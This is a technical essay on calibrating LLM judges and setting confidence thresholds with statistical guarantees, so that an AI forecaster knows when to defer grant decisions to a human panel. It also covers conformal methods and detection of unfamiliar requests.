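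Real preferences mattered more on the second dataset, TL;DR, which consists of summaries. Random labels reduced ECE from 0.196 for the verdict token to 0.079, about three-quarters of the improvement achieved with individual labels, which reduced it to 0.039. But random labels barely changed AUROC (0.734, against 0.731 for the verdict token), while individual labels raised it to 0.755. For summaries, the AUROC results support Jung and colleagues' conclusion that simulating diverse annotators helps. Individual labels were only slightly better than majority labels on both datasets, so a foundation that recorded only the panel's decisions could still use the method.

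Weaker models gained the most in calibration. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B, a small open model, had an ECE of 0.374 with the verdict token and 0.075 with simulated annotators, below GPT-4-turbo's 0.095. But its AUROC of 0.632 was still far below GPT-4-turbo's 0.723, so choosing by ECE alone would favor Mistral-7B even though it is worse at identifying its own mistakes.

Even with an AUROC of 0.723, flagging the lowest-scored forecasts can miss most errors. Suppose the foundation's forecaster makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the scores of right and wrong forecasts follow two bell curves of equal width. If the assistant flags its 100 lowest scores, it would catch one error with random scores, about three with an AUROC of 0.642, and six or seven with an AUROC of 0.723. Simulated Annotators therefore doubled the number of errors caught in this calculation but left more than 90 unflagged.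 Catching 60 errors, the number the panel corrected in the example month, would require an AUROC of roughly 0.98.

### As accurate as one person, too sure of the panel

GPT-4 was already known to agree with the human majority about as often as an average human annotator does. Jung and colleagues found that the probabilities it assigned to its verdict tokens and the confidence percentages it stated both overestimated how often it agreed with that majority. Both findings can hold because a model can match one person's accuracy without accurately estimating how many other people would take the same view.

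Suppose that on every deadline request, 75% of the people who might sit on the panel favor one side. One of them, picked at random, is on the majority's side 75% of the time, so a forecaster that reasons like that person will also be right 75% of the time. But each file may look clear to that person, so the forecaster gives its verdicts a score of 97%, which is 22 percentage points too high. The score measures how firmly one person holds a view, but the foundation wanted the chance that the panel agrees.

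Li and colleagues show that whenever people are divided, anyone who reports a plain yes or no does worse under a strictly proper scoring rule than someone who reports the actual split. In the deadline example, a member who treats their own vote as certain has an expected Brier score of 0.375 against the vote of another random member. Reporting 75% for the more popular side halves that score to 0.1875. Researchers who run human evaluations already act on this by collecting several people's answers instead of asking one person how sure they are.

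Simulated Annotators works partly because it reintroduces variation between standpoints. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each chatbot comparison in a sample. On average, 81.5% of people chose the more popular answer where the system had abstained, and 90.2% did where it had given a verdict. The length of the answers and the overlap in their wording did not differ significantly between the two sets of comparisons, so the system does not seem to have used those as shortcuts.

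Models still do worse on cases where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared model scores with human ratings of 500 pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.43 over all pairs and 0.25 over the 60% on which people disagreed most. Part of this drop is probably a statistical effect, because average ratings of contested pairs cluster near the middle, and a narrower range of ratings tends to lower the correlation.

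*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models grade answers that three experts had also graded. Of these models, 27 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better. The test used no confidence scores, so a foundation that chose its forecaster from those 27 would still not know whether the forecaster is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

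### Judges and reward models since 2024

The strongest models have become much better at stating how confident they are, at least on questions with definite answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Where Claude was miscalibrated, it was underconfident. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Newer models are not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.367.

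Calibration varies similarly among judges. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated percentages ranged from 0.118 for Qwen3-235B to 0.742 for Mistral-Nemo. Much of that range reflects differences in accuracy. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, so high confidence was bound to produce a large calibration error. GPT-4o's stated percentages were poorly calibrated (0.393), but confidence derived from its verdict token (0.451) or from repeated sampling (0.471) was worse.

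The foundation's forecaster has to predict people, and the evidence there is less encouraging. Radharapu and colleagues included pairs labelled with real human preferences. On these pairs, ECE across eight open models ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 for stated percentages, from 0.07 to 0.33 for repeated sampling, and from 0.04 to 0.17 for probes. Probes did better than stated percentages for all eight models. Jung and colleagues had earlier measured an ECE of 0.215 for GPT-4-turbo's stated percentages. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ and the eight models were not the leading ones of their time, but it doesn't suggest that stated percentages had become well calibrated.

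Developers train *reward models* on human preferences to score answers, and they report that these models have also improved. *WildReward* (2026) applies Platt scaling to the difference between two answers' scores and reports a calibration error below 3%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 5.2% for its own model and 26.7% for a general-purpose baseline. Both papers tested on public benchmarks where each answer has a settled label, and *WildReward* fitted its scaling on half of the same dataset it used for the test. According to *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate, though the correlation is imperfect.

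Recalibration on one kind of case doesn't carry over reliably to another. Afrin and Shihab also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in their study. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while fitting the same formula to 16 labelled cases from the task at hand improved the score by 0.052. This result comes from a single model, and the labels recorded correctness rather than an overseer's verdict. But the method needs so few labelled cases that the foundation could fit one formula for budget transfers and another for reporting extensions.

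The ability to rank errors has improved much less than calibration. On JudgeBench, using a probe instead of Llama 70B's stated percentage cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.077 but left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.581 compared with 0.580. Across the seven judges for which Radharapu and colleagues report an AUROC, the probe's ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. They tested this only on objective questions. Of these studies, only Jung and colleagues measured AUROC against human preferences, and the models they used are now old, so it is unknown whether current models are better at spotting their own mistakes about people.

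The foundation could measure this itself, but its file of 500 cases is small for the purpose. If the forecaster is right 99% of the time and the filed cases are typical, it gets about five of them wrong. An AUROC estimated from five errors can easily be off by 0.2. A probe would have the same five examples of failure to learn from, whereas Radharapu and colleagues used about 23,000 judged pairs. Simulated panel members are a more practical start, since each prompt needs only a few past votes. Each deliberated case will then add a verdict to compare with its score.

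## Setting a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A confidence score has no effect until the foundation chooses a threshold. The assistant then acts on forecasts that score at or above the threshold and abstains on the rest. Chow's rule for rejecting cases sets the threshold by comparing costs. If a wrong forecast costs e, a deliberation costs d, and the forecast is right with probability p, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. The assistant should act when

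(1 − p) × e < d, which means p > 1 − d/e.

Suppose a deliberation costs $100 and a wrong decision on a budget transfer costs $2,000. Then d/e is 5%, and the assistant should act only if its confidence is above 95%. If wrongly ending a grant costs $100,000, the threshold for that decision is 99.9%. If a wrong decision on a two-week extension costs only $150, the threshold is 33%. Confidence in a yes-or-no forecast is never below 50%, so the assistant should never escalate an extension.

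The rule works only if the score is a true probability. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when a user assumes this. They wanted GPT-4-turbo to agree with the majority of human annotators on at least 90% of the summary comparisons it judged, so they accepted every verdict with a score of at least 90%. With a calibrated score, this threshold would have been stricter than necessary, because most accepted verdicts would have scored above it. But the accepted verdicts reached the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the target was 85% and the method reached it in one of 1,000 splits.

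### Why the observed error rate needs a margin

The foundation can instead ignore what the scores claim and count how often forecasts above each threshold were wrong. For this it needs a *calibration set*, which consists of cases with known considered verdicts that the forecaster did not see in training. The 500 verdicts on file can serve. Suppose the foundation wants an error rate of at most 5% among the forecasts it accepts, and its forecaster is weaker than the one in the earlier example month:

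| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 97% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 94% | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 92% | 350 | 14 | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 400 | 19 | 4.75% | 6.4% |

The lowest threshold with an observed error rate below 5% is 90%, but its true error rate could easily be higher than the 19 errors in 400 cases suggest. With 300 accepted cases and a true error rate of 4%, for example, the file would contain nine or fewer errors (3%) about 24% of the time. Searching for the most lenient threshold that passes makes an underestimate more likely, because the search tends to select a threshold where the file happens to contain too few errors.

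Jung and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. With 500 calibration cases and GPT-4-turbo as the judge, they took the lowest threshold whose observed error rate was below the target. The accepted verdicts then met the target on new cases in 47.5% of splits for the summaries and 54.4% for Chatbot Arena. A success rate of about half would be expected when the threshold is set to just meet the target, with no margin for error.

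### Lowering the threshold one step at a time

*Fixed-sequence testing* adds the missing margin. In the version that Jung and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration verdicts, choose a target error rate α, an acceptable chance of failure δ, and a list of thresholds from strictest to most lenient.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
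3. Compute the upper bound R⁺, the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would still have a probability of at least δ: R⁺ = max { R : P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ }.
4. If R⁺ is no higher than α, move to the next threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop, and keep the last threshold that passed.

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent cases that each have probability R of being wrong. The last column of the table uses δ = 10%. At the 94% threshold, the observed error rate is 3%. If the true rate were 4.7%, nine or fewer errors would occur only 10% of the time, so the bound is 4.7% and the threshold passes. At 92%, the observed rate of 4% is below the target, but the bound of 5.7% is above it, so the procedure stops and the foundation uses 94%.

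*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) puts this procedure into a general framework, in which testing one threshold after another needs no correction for the number of tests. The foundation can end up with a bad threshold only if the first threshold on the list with a true error rate above 5% passes, which has a probability of at most 10%. The chance of failure therefore stays at most 10%, however many thresholds come after that one. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds on the list, nine errors in 300 would then give a bound of 7.4% instead of 4.7%.

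The error guarantee holds for any order of thresholds, as long as the foundation fixes the order without looking at the calibration verdicts. A bad order only makes the procedure stop too early. For example, with a 5% target, a threshold with no errors passes only if at least 45 cases qualify, so a procedure that starts at 99.9% confidence, where perhaps ten cases qualify, would stop at once and certify nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the order and dividing δ among them.

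### The cost of a strict target

A foundation might reasonably want an error rate below 5%, but the number of verdicts it needs grows quickly as the target rate falls. If none of n accepted forecasts is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate at confidence level 1 − δ is 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ = 10%, certifying an error rate of 1% takes 230 accepted forecasts with no errors, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,302.

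One error raises the first of these numbers to 388, and two errors raise it to 531, which is more cases than the foundation has on file. A 99% accurate forecaster makes about five errors on the file. Certifying a 1% error rate would then require a confidence score that puts at least four of them below the threshold and still leaves 388 cases above it.

For a 0.1% target, the foundation would need at least 1,802 more verdicts, which would take up all of the panel's time for 18 months. Even then, a forecaster with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target, would have only a 32% chance of making no errors in 2,302 cases, so it would usually fail this test.

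### The results of *Trust or Escalate*

Jung and colleagues combined fixed-sequence testing with their Simulated Annotators score and a *cascade* of judges. A cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and so on. If the last model also abstains, the cascade gives no verdict. At the foundation, those cases would go to the panel.

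Calibration follows the same order. The first judge gets its threshold from the whole calibration set, and each later judge gets its threshold from the cases on which all earlier judges abstained. With three judges, each test uses δ/3. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it can exceed the target only if at least one judge's error rate does, and the chance of that is at most δ.

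With 500 calibration cases, δ = 10% and 1,000 random splits, the main results were:

| Data and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries, 90% | Score of at least 90%, GPT-4-turbo | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | Threshold without a margin, GPT-4-turbo | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Fixed-sequence cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Score of at least 85%, GPT-4-turbo | 95.2% | 0.1% |
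| | Threshold without a margin, GPT-4-turbo | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Fixed-sequence cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade met its target about as often as the δ = 10% guarantee requires, with almost the same coverage as the threshold without a margin. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the cascade also used other judges and a better confidence score. To reach 90% agreement on summaries, the system still had to leave 44% of the comparisons undecided.

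On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo decided only 17.5% of the comparisons that received a verdict, and weaker judges decided the rest. At a lower target of 80%, a cascade without any GPT-4 model covered 68.3% of cases, at about an eighth of the cost of asking GPT-4-turbo about every case once. But these low costs come from versions with a single simulated annotator. The 85% cascade cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4-turbo run per case with five annotators and 0.66 times as much with one, and using one lowered coverage by only 2.3 percentage points.

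A cascade would also make it harder to set a threshold from the foundation's small file. With two judges, each test would use δ = 5%, and the upper bound on the error rate, given nine errors in 300 cases, would rise from 4.7% to 5.2%. The 94% threshold from the example would then fail. The second judge's threshold would have to pass its test on the cases the first judge did not accept, which are fewer and harder.

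Jung and colleagues also tested whether the guarantee holds when the cases change. They divided Chatbot Arena so that no chatbot's answers appeared in both the calibration set and the test set. For targets from 75% to 90%, the cascade still met the target in 90.7% to 92.5% of splits. At the 85% target, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the main experiment. The result is encouraging, but the shift was mild, because only the chatbots changed and the questions and human judgments came from the same source. The closest equivalent at the foundation would be new grantees who make familiar requests. A kind of request that the panel has never considered would be a much harder test.

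### A limit on unflagged errors

At 60% coverage, as in the example with 300 accepted cases, the foundation would have 4,000 decisions a month left for a panel that can hear 100. The other 3,900 would have to wait or receive some safe default. Fixed-sequence testing lets coverage fall as far as needed to control the error rate, but the foundation needs about 99% coverage for the panel to hear every abstention.

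The foundation can instead fix coverage and ask what error rate it can certify. It can find the score that 1% of forecasts fall below without knowing any verdicts, so it has only one threshold to test. If the earlier forecaster with five errors on file has one of them among its five lowest scores, the assistant accepts 495 cases with four errors. The 90% upper bound on the error rate is then 1.6%, or about 160 unflagged errors a month.

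*Conformal risk control* offers a weaker promise that needs less data. Its guarantee concerns an average over all the calibration sets the foundation might have drawn, as well as over new cases. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates the original rule. It applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold rises. An unflagged error is a loss of this kind: count 1 if the assistant accepts a wrong forecast and 0 otherwise. The rule then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

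(errors among accepted cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the size of the whole calibration set. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next case as though it were certain to be an unflagged error. With 500 verdicts and α = 1%, the rule allows four errors above the threshold, since 5/501 is just under 1%. The foundation could therefore expect at most 100 unflagged errors in 10,000 decisions. From the same four errors, the 90% bound allowed for 160. The smallest file that can support a limit of 0.1% has 999 verdicts instead of 2,302.

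In return, the foundation gives up any assurance about its own file. If the average over many possible files is 100 errors a month, some files lead to 60 and others to 150. A company that recalibrates every week could accept this variation, because the good and bad weeks would tend to even out. A foundation that calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year has more reason to want the 90% bound.

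### SCOPE and the problem of selective risk

The simple rule limits unflagged errors as a share of all cases. It does not limit selective risk, the error rate among the cases the assistant accepts. Selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises, and can increase if most of the forecasts removed are correct. According to Angelopoulos, the original rule "can fail arbitrarily badly" for losses that behave this way.

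Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, proposed a rule for this case. Every correct accepted forecast adds α to a budget and every wrong one subtracts 1 − α. The rule accepts as many cases as possible while the budget stays at 1 or more, which is the same as requiring

(errors among accepted cases + 1) / (number of accepted cases) ≤ α.

The foundation's table has 19 errors among 400 cases. SCOPE would accept all 400, because (19 + 1)/400 is exactly 5%, whereas fixed-sequence testing stopped at 300. With no errors, SCOPE would certify a 1% error rate from 100 verdicts.

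SCOPE's theorem states that selective risk, averaged over calibration sets and new cases, stays at or below α if the cases are exchangeable. As stated, this cannot be right. If every forecast has a 6% chance of being wrong whatever its score, no threshold can meet a 5% target. But 29% of the time, the 20 highest-scoring calibration forecasts are all correct, and SCOPE then accepts at least those, since 1/20 is 5%. Whenever it accepts anything, 6% of the new forecasts it accepts will be wrong, so the selective risk averages 6%. The proof wrongly assumes that a threshold performs as well, on average, on a new case as on the cases used to choose it. Fixed-sequence testing can also certify a threshold here by luck, but its stated 10% chance of failure allows for that.

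Angelopoulos keeps the guarantee for a similar rule by adding an allowance for instability. Let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves, in the ranking of scores, when one case drops out of the data. The selective risk is then at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

If K averages 3 for the foundation, a 5% target with 500 verdicts becomes a guarantee of 6.1%. He expects K to be small when the scores rank errors reasonably well, and the foundation could estimate K by resampling its own file. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The excess over the target grows only logarithmically with the number of thresholds tried and shrinks as the calibration set grows, but it cannot generally be eliminated without further assumptions.

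In SCOPE's own experiments, the excess was too small to notice. Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on three sets of human preferences, with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target. The error rate among accepted verdicts averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% over 1,000 splits. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest model on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, to 98.3% for a larger model on RewardBench. Coverage was already close to its final level with 200 to 500 calibration cases. But error rates varied between splits. For a specialised judge also tested on MT-Bench, the mean was 9.8% and the standard deviation 2.3 percentage points, so a large share of individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

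SCOPE computes its confidence score by having the judge compare two answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities, which reduces bias toward whichever answer comes first. On MT-Bench, SCOPE covered 24.6% to 54.3% of cases, while the SCOPE researchers' version of *Trust or Escalate* covered 17.1% to 22.6%. This comparison overstates the advantage of SCOPE's threshold rule because their version used a confidence score with only three possible values, so in practice it could accept little beyond the cases on which all five simulated annotators agreed. In the original method, Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities, which gives a much finer score.

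In their test with false labels, reversing a random 10% of the calibration labels cut the largest model's coverage on MT-Bench from 54.8% to 2.2% and its error rate from 9.9% to 2.2%. The false labels were counted as errors by the judge, which made the rule far too cautious. Hasty verdicts in the foundation's file could have the same effect and overload the panel with cases that the assistant had forecast correctly. Random mistakes are at least safe, because they make the threshold too strict. But if the old verdicts share a consistent bias, such as approving whatever the chair proposed, a forecaster that has learnt the same bias will look accurate and the threshold will be too low.

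### Choosing among many options

So far each forecast has had two possible answers, but a panel may also have to pick one of ten applicants for a leftover grant. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, argue that confidence becomes a poor guide when there are many options, because the model has to spread its probability over all of them. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and checked how often agreement with humans was lower rather than higher at the stricter one. For Qwen2.5-72B judging summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20.

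Their method has two stages:

1. For each calibration case, find where the judge ranked the option that humans preferred. Choose a shortlist length k so that the top k options will include the preferred one with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 500 cases and α = 10%, k is the 451st smallest of these ranks.
2. Measure the gap between the judge's top choice and its closest rival on the shortlist. Use fixed-sequence testing to set a threshold for that gap, so that the error rate is at most ε when the shortlist contains the preferred option. Abstain if the gap is too small.

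The accepted choices should then be right with probability at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), which is 81% if both error rates are 10%. The shortlist result assumes only exchangeability. The combined result also assumes that shortlists miss the preferred option less often as the gap grows, which the researchers support with data but cannot guarantee.

With ten candidate summaries, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with humans 58% of the time when it had to answer every case. With the two-stage method, it answered 70% of cases and met the 81% agreement target in 96.8% of splits. With the corresponding single-stage method, it answered 56% of cases and met the target in 76.4% of splits. A cascade of three models using the two-stage method answered 81% of cases.

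Some of these figures contradict each other and need an independent check. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, one single-stage method's agreement averaged 74% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, yet it reportedly exceeded 81% in 47.6% of splits. No set of results with that mean and spread can exceed 81% more than about 13% of the time. The explanation is also doubtful. *Learn then Test* implies that a score that ranks cases badly should reduce coverage but leave the error guarantee intact. A limited test set could lower the measured success rate from 90% to perhaps 80%, but not to 48%. The shortlist still makes sense for the ten applicants because it may let the assistant act on more cases, but the evidence that single-stage guarantees fail with many options is weak.

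### What the guarantee covers

For the foundation's 94% threshold, the guarantee from fixed-sequence testing has this form:

P(true error rate among accepted cases ≤ 5%) ≥ 90%.

The 90% refers to the random draw of the calibration set. If 100 foundations each drew 500 verdicts and followed the procedure, about 90 or more of them would have an error rate of 5% or less. The others would have a higher error rate and could not tell from their records. Even a 5% error rate also allows an average of 300 wrong decisions a month if 6,000 are accepted.

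The guarantee limits the average error rate across accepted forecasts, not the chance of error in each one, so some accepted forecasts may not be worth the risk. In the foundation's table, lowering the threshold from 97% to 94% added 100 accepted cases and six errors. The error rate in that group was 6%, above the 5% target, but the 200 safer cases brought the average down to 3%. With a deliberation cost of $100 and an error cost of $2,000, Chow's rule would instead send any case with a chance of error above 5% to the panel, however safe the other cases are.

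The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one kind of decision is much higher. Suppose that 5,700 of the 6,000 accepted decisions are routine and 2% of them are wrong, while the other 300 are decisions to end a grant and half of them are wrong. That makes 114 + 150 = 264 errors, an overall rate of 4.4%, which would still meet the foundation's target.

All of these guarantees also assume exchangeability, which means the calibration cases and new cases could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. The foundation's file may not meet this condition even on the first day. If the panel heard those 500 cases because someone thought they were difficult, they are not a random sample of the 10,000 decisions that arrive each month. The threshold might then be too cautious for routine requests and too lenient for kinds of request that nobody thought to refer. Badshah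 and colleagues found that SCOPE exceeded its error limit when they calibrated it on an easier benchmark than the one they tested it on. The calibration set also has to exclude any past votes that appear in the assistant's prompts.

A foundation that wants a guarantee for each kind of request has to define the kinds in advance, recognise them before the verdict is known, and have enough verdicts for each. *Learn then Test* allows for several error rates with separate limits. If the foundation uses one threshold for all requests, it can lower it only while the upper bound on the error rate for every kind stays below that kind's target. Each test can use the full δ, because a threshold that gives any kind too many errors passes only if that kind passes its own test. But at a 5% target, each kind needs at least 45 accepted verdicts without an error, or 77 with one. For ten kinds of request,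 50 verdicts each would be just enough if the forecaster made no mistakes.

Separate thresholds would let the assistant act more freely on easy kinds of request. But for all ten guarantees to hold together with 90% confidence, each test gets δ = 1% and needs 90 verdicts without an error, or 900 in total. Rare decisions are the hardest to cover. If the foundation considers ending two grants a month and the panel hears both cases, collecting 45 verdicts will take almost two years. Until then, the panel should decide all such cases itself.

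## Recognising cases unlike those already deliberated

The thresholds in the previous section hold only for new cases that resemble those in the foundation's file, and a high confidence score doesn't show that a case does. Suppose a grantee asks for no money, only for permission to use the foundation's name in an election campaign. The panel has never judged such a request. But the forecaster has learnt that the panel approves cheap requests, and this one costs nothing, so the forecaster predicts approval with 99% confidence. Its only options are "approve" and "refuse", so the score can't indicate that the panel has never considered this kind of request.

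Language models make confident mistakes on unfamiliar material. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every LLM judge tested on prose without a reference answer did about as well as chance but was still confident. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to choose among listed options on four kinds of task, such as sorting news stories by topic, and then tested it on customers' messages to a bank and posts about financial news. Of the 5% of decisions it was most confident in, 30% to 60% were wrong. The foundation therefore needs a separate check on how different a case is from those the panel has heard.

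### Measuring distance from the file

Most detectors start from an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The foundation would compute one embedding for each of the 500 cases on file and one for the new request. *Nearest-neighbour distance* then takes three steps:

1. Measure the distance from the new request to each of the 500 cases.
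2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest, for example the fifth, and flag the request if it exceeds a cut-off.

*Mahalanobis distance* compares the request with the average of the file and allows for the way features vary together. If z is the new embedding, μ the average and Σ the covariance matrix, then

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose the only two features are a grant's size and length, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.9. A large, long grant at (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance D of 2.1 from the average, while a large, short grant at (2, −2) has a D of 8.9, although both are equally far from the average in straight-line distance. D can miss unfamiliar cases because it measures distance from a single average. If the deliberated cases consist of deadline extensions and budget transfers, a request that resembles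 neither may fall halfway between the two groups, close to the average but far from every actual case.

Density methods fit a model to past texts and flag a new text if the model gives it a low probability. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies this idea to reward models, treating a response as outside the reward model's training data if a model of that data gives any token in the response zero probability. For the foundation, the sum of log-probabilities would be a poor score because it falls with every extra word, so a long routine file could look stranger than a short odd one.

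The choice of detector can greatly affect how well a system recognises unfamiliar cases. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) compared several detectors on software that looks for security flaws in code. Distance to the nearest neighbour, on rescaled embeddings, separated unfamiliar from familiar code with an AUROC of 0.739. Mahalanobis distance on the raw embeddings reached 0.547, barely better than chance.

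### Combining distance with past mistakes

An unusual case is worth the panel's time only if the forecast for it may be wrong. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, therefore asked which score best separates right forecasts from wrong ones. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the answer as a likelihood ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c is the density of cases that the model gets right and p_w the density of cases it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of right forecasts, a cut-off on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. A confidence score that gave the true chance of being right on each individual case would rank cases in the same order, so distance can help only where confidence falls short of that.

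Nobody knows the two densities, so Heng and Soh approximate them with distances. Their Δ-KNN score uses u, the distance to the k-th nearest case that the model got right, and v, the distance to the k-th nearest case that it got wrong:

s(x) = log v − log u.

In practice they average the logarithms over the k nearest cases. Δ-MDS serves the same purpose using two Mahalanobis distances. They also add either score to another score based on the model's own output, such as the *logit margin*, the gap between its two highest scores before it turns them into probabilities.

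They tested the scores on ImageNet photographs with six altered versions of that collection, and on Amazon reviews whose test set differed from the training set. The table gives a normalised measure of ranking, on which 0 means that every wrong answer ranks below every right one and 1 is what a random order would score:

| Score | Images | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.387 | 0.401 |
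| Mahalanobis distance | 0.569 | 0.750 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.474 | 0.711 |
| Logit margin | 0.200 | 0.410 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.225 | 0.412 |
| Δ-KNN with logit margin | 0.163 | 0.394 |

Plain distance did worse than plain confidence in both columns, and much worse on the reviews. The likelihood-ratio versions made up most of the shortfall, but on the reviews even the best combination, Δ-MDS with the highest probability, was only slightly better than confidence alone, scoring 0.387 against 0.401. The logit margin's advantage on images would not carry over to the foundation either, because with only two possible verdicts the margin and the highest probability rank cases the same way.

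The foundation would also have too few mistakes to learn from. Heng and Soh found that k works best between 25 and 50, but the file contains only about five wrong forecasts.

A likelihood ratio can also hide how unfamiliar a request is. A request that lies 0.5 from the nearest right forecasts and 1 from the nearest wrong ones has a Δ-KNN score of 0.69, and swapping the distances changes the score to −0.69. The request to use the foundation's name might lie 10 from the right forecasts and 10.2 from the wrong ones, which gives 0.02. It would then rank as safer than a familiar case that resembles an old mistake, even though it is far from both groups. The foundation would have to check the distance itself as well as the ratio.

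### Turning a distance into a p-value

A distance of 10 means nothing until the foundation knows how far out its ordinary cases lie. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied a conversion that works for any detector:

p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as far out as the new case) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 500 calibration cases lie at least as far out as the new request, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 1%. The same procedure must measure all 501 distances. Bates and colleagues fit the detector on one set of cases and use a separate set for the count, but a foundation with only 500 cases can add the new request to them and measure each of the 501 against the other 500.

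A p-value threshold controls the rate of false alarms. If the new request is exchangeable with the 500, and no two distances tie, it is equally likely to hold any of the 501 distance ranks, so the chance that it is among the five farthest is 5/501. A rule that flags every case with p of 1% or less will therefore flag about 1% of familiar cases. At the foundation that is 100 a month, which would fill the panel's calendar even if every request were familiar.

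A stricter cut-off helps only up to a point. The smallest p-value that 500 cases can produce is 1/501, and with 10,000 requests a month, about 20 familiar ones would reach it by chance. If five new requests reached it too, no cut-off could separate them from the other 20. A standard remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags, and Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds on average with these p-values. But with 10,000 requests and a limit of 50%, the procedure would flag either at least 40 requests or none.

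As with conformal risk control, the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over possible files. For a detector fixed in advance, about one file in ten would give a true false-alarm rate above 1.6%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a cut-off that keeps the rate below a limit with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of staying under 1%, the foundation could flag a request only if at most one of the 500 cases lies at least as far out as the request.

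The false-alarm guarantee does not measure how many dangerous cases the check will catch. A detector that gave each request a random score would have the same guarantee, but it would flag only 1% of dangerous requests, the same share as harmless ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that how well the method flags outliers depends on the score it uses.

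### When the mix of cases changes

Sometimes the kinds of request stay the same and only their proportions change. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* when, in addition, the panel would still give the same verdict on the same case. The foundation can then keep using its file if it counts some cases more heavily than others. The weight is the *density ratio*,

w(x) = (how common case x is among new requests) / (how common it is in the file).

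*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the idea with two groups. Suppose the foundation's file holds 450 extensions and 50 budget transfers, and new requests divide evenly between the two. Each extension gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each transfer gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the forecaster is wrong on 1% of extensions and 6% of transfers, its error rate is 1.5% on the file and 3.5% when weighted for the new mix.

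Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built these weights into conformal prediction, which returns a set or range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. They tested the method by predicting the noise that aircraft wing sections make, with a target probability of 90%. After they changed the mix of test cases, the ranges contained the true value 82.2% of the time with the ordinary method and 90.8% with the exact weights. The exact weights are unknown in practice, so they also estimated them by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a case probability p̂ of being new, the estimated weight is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant that cancels. With the estimated weights, the ranges contained the true value 91.0% of the time. Estimating them required no outcomes for the new cases, which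 suits a foundation that has thousands of requests and few verdicts. However, the wing data had only five features, and Tibshirani and colleagues warn that the weights are hard to estimate when there are many.

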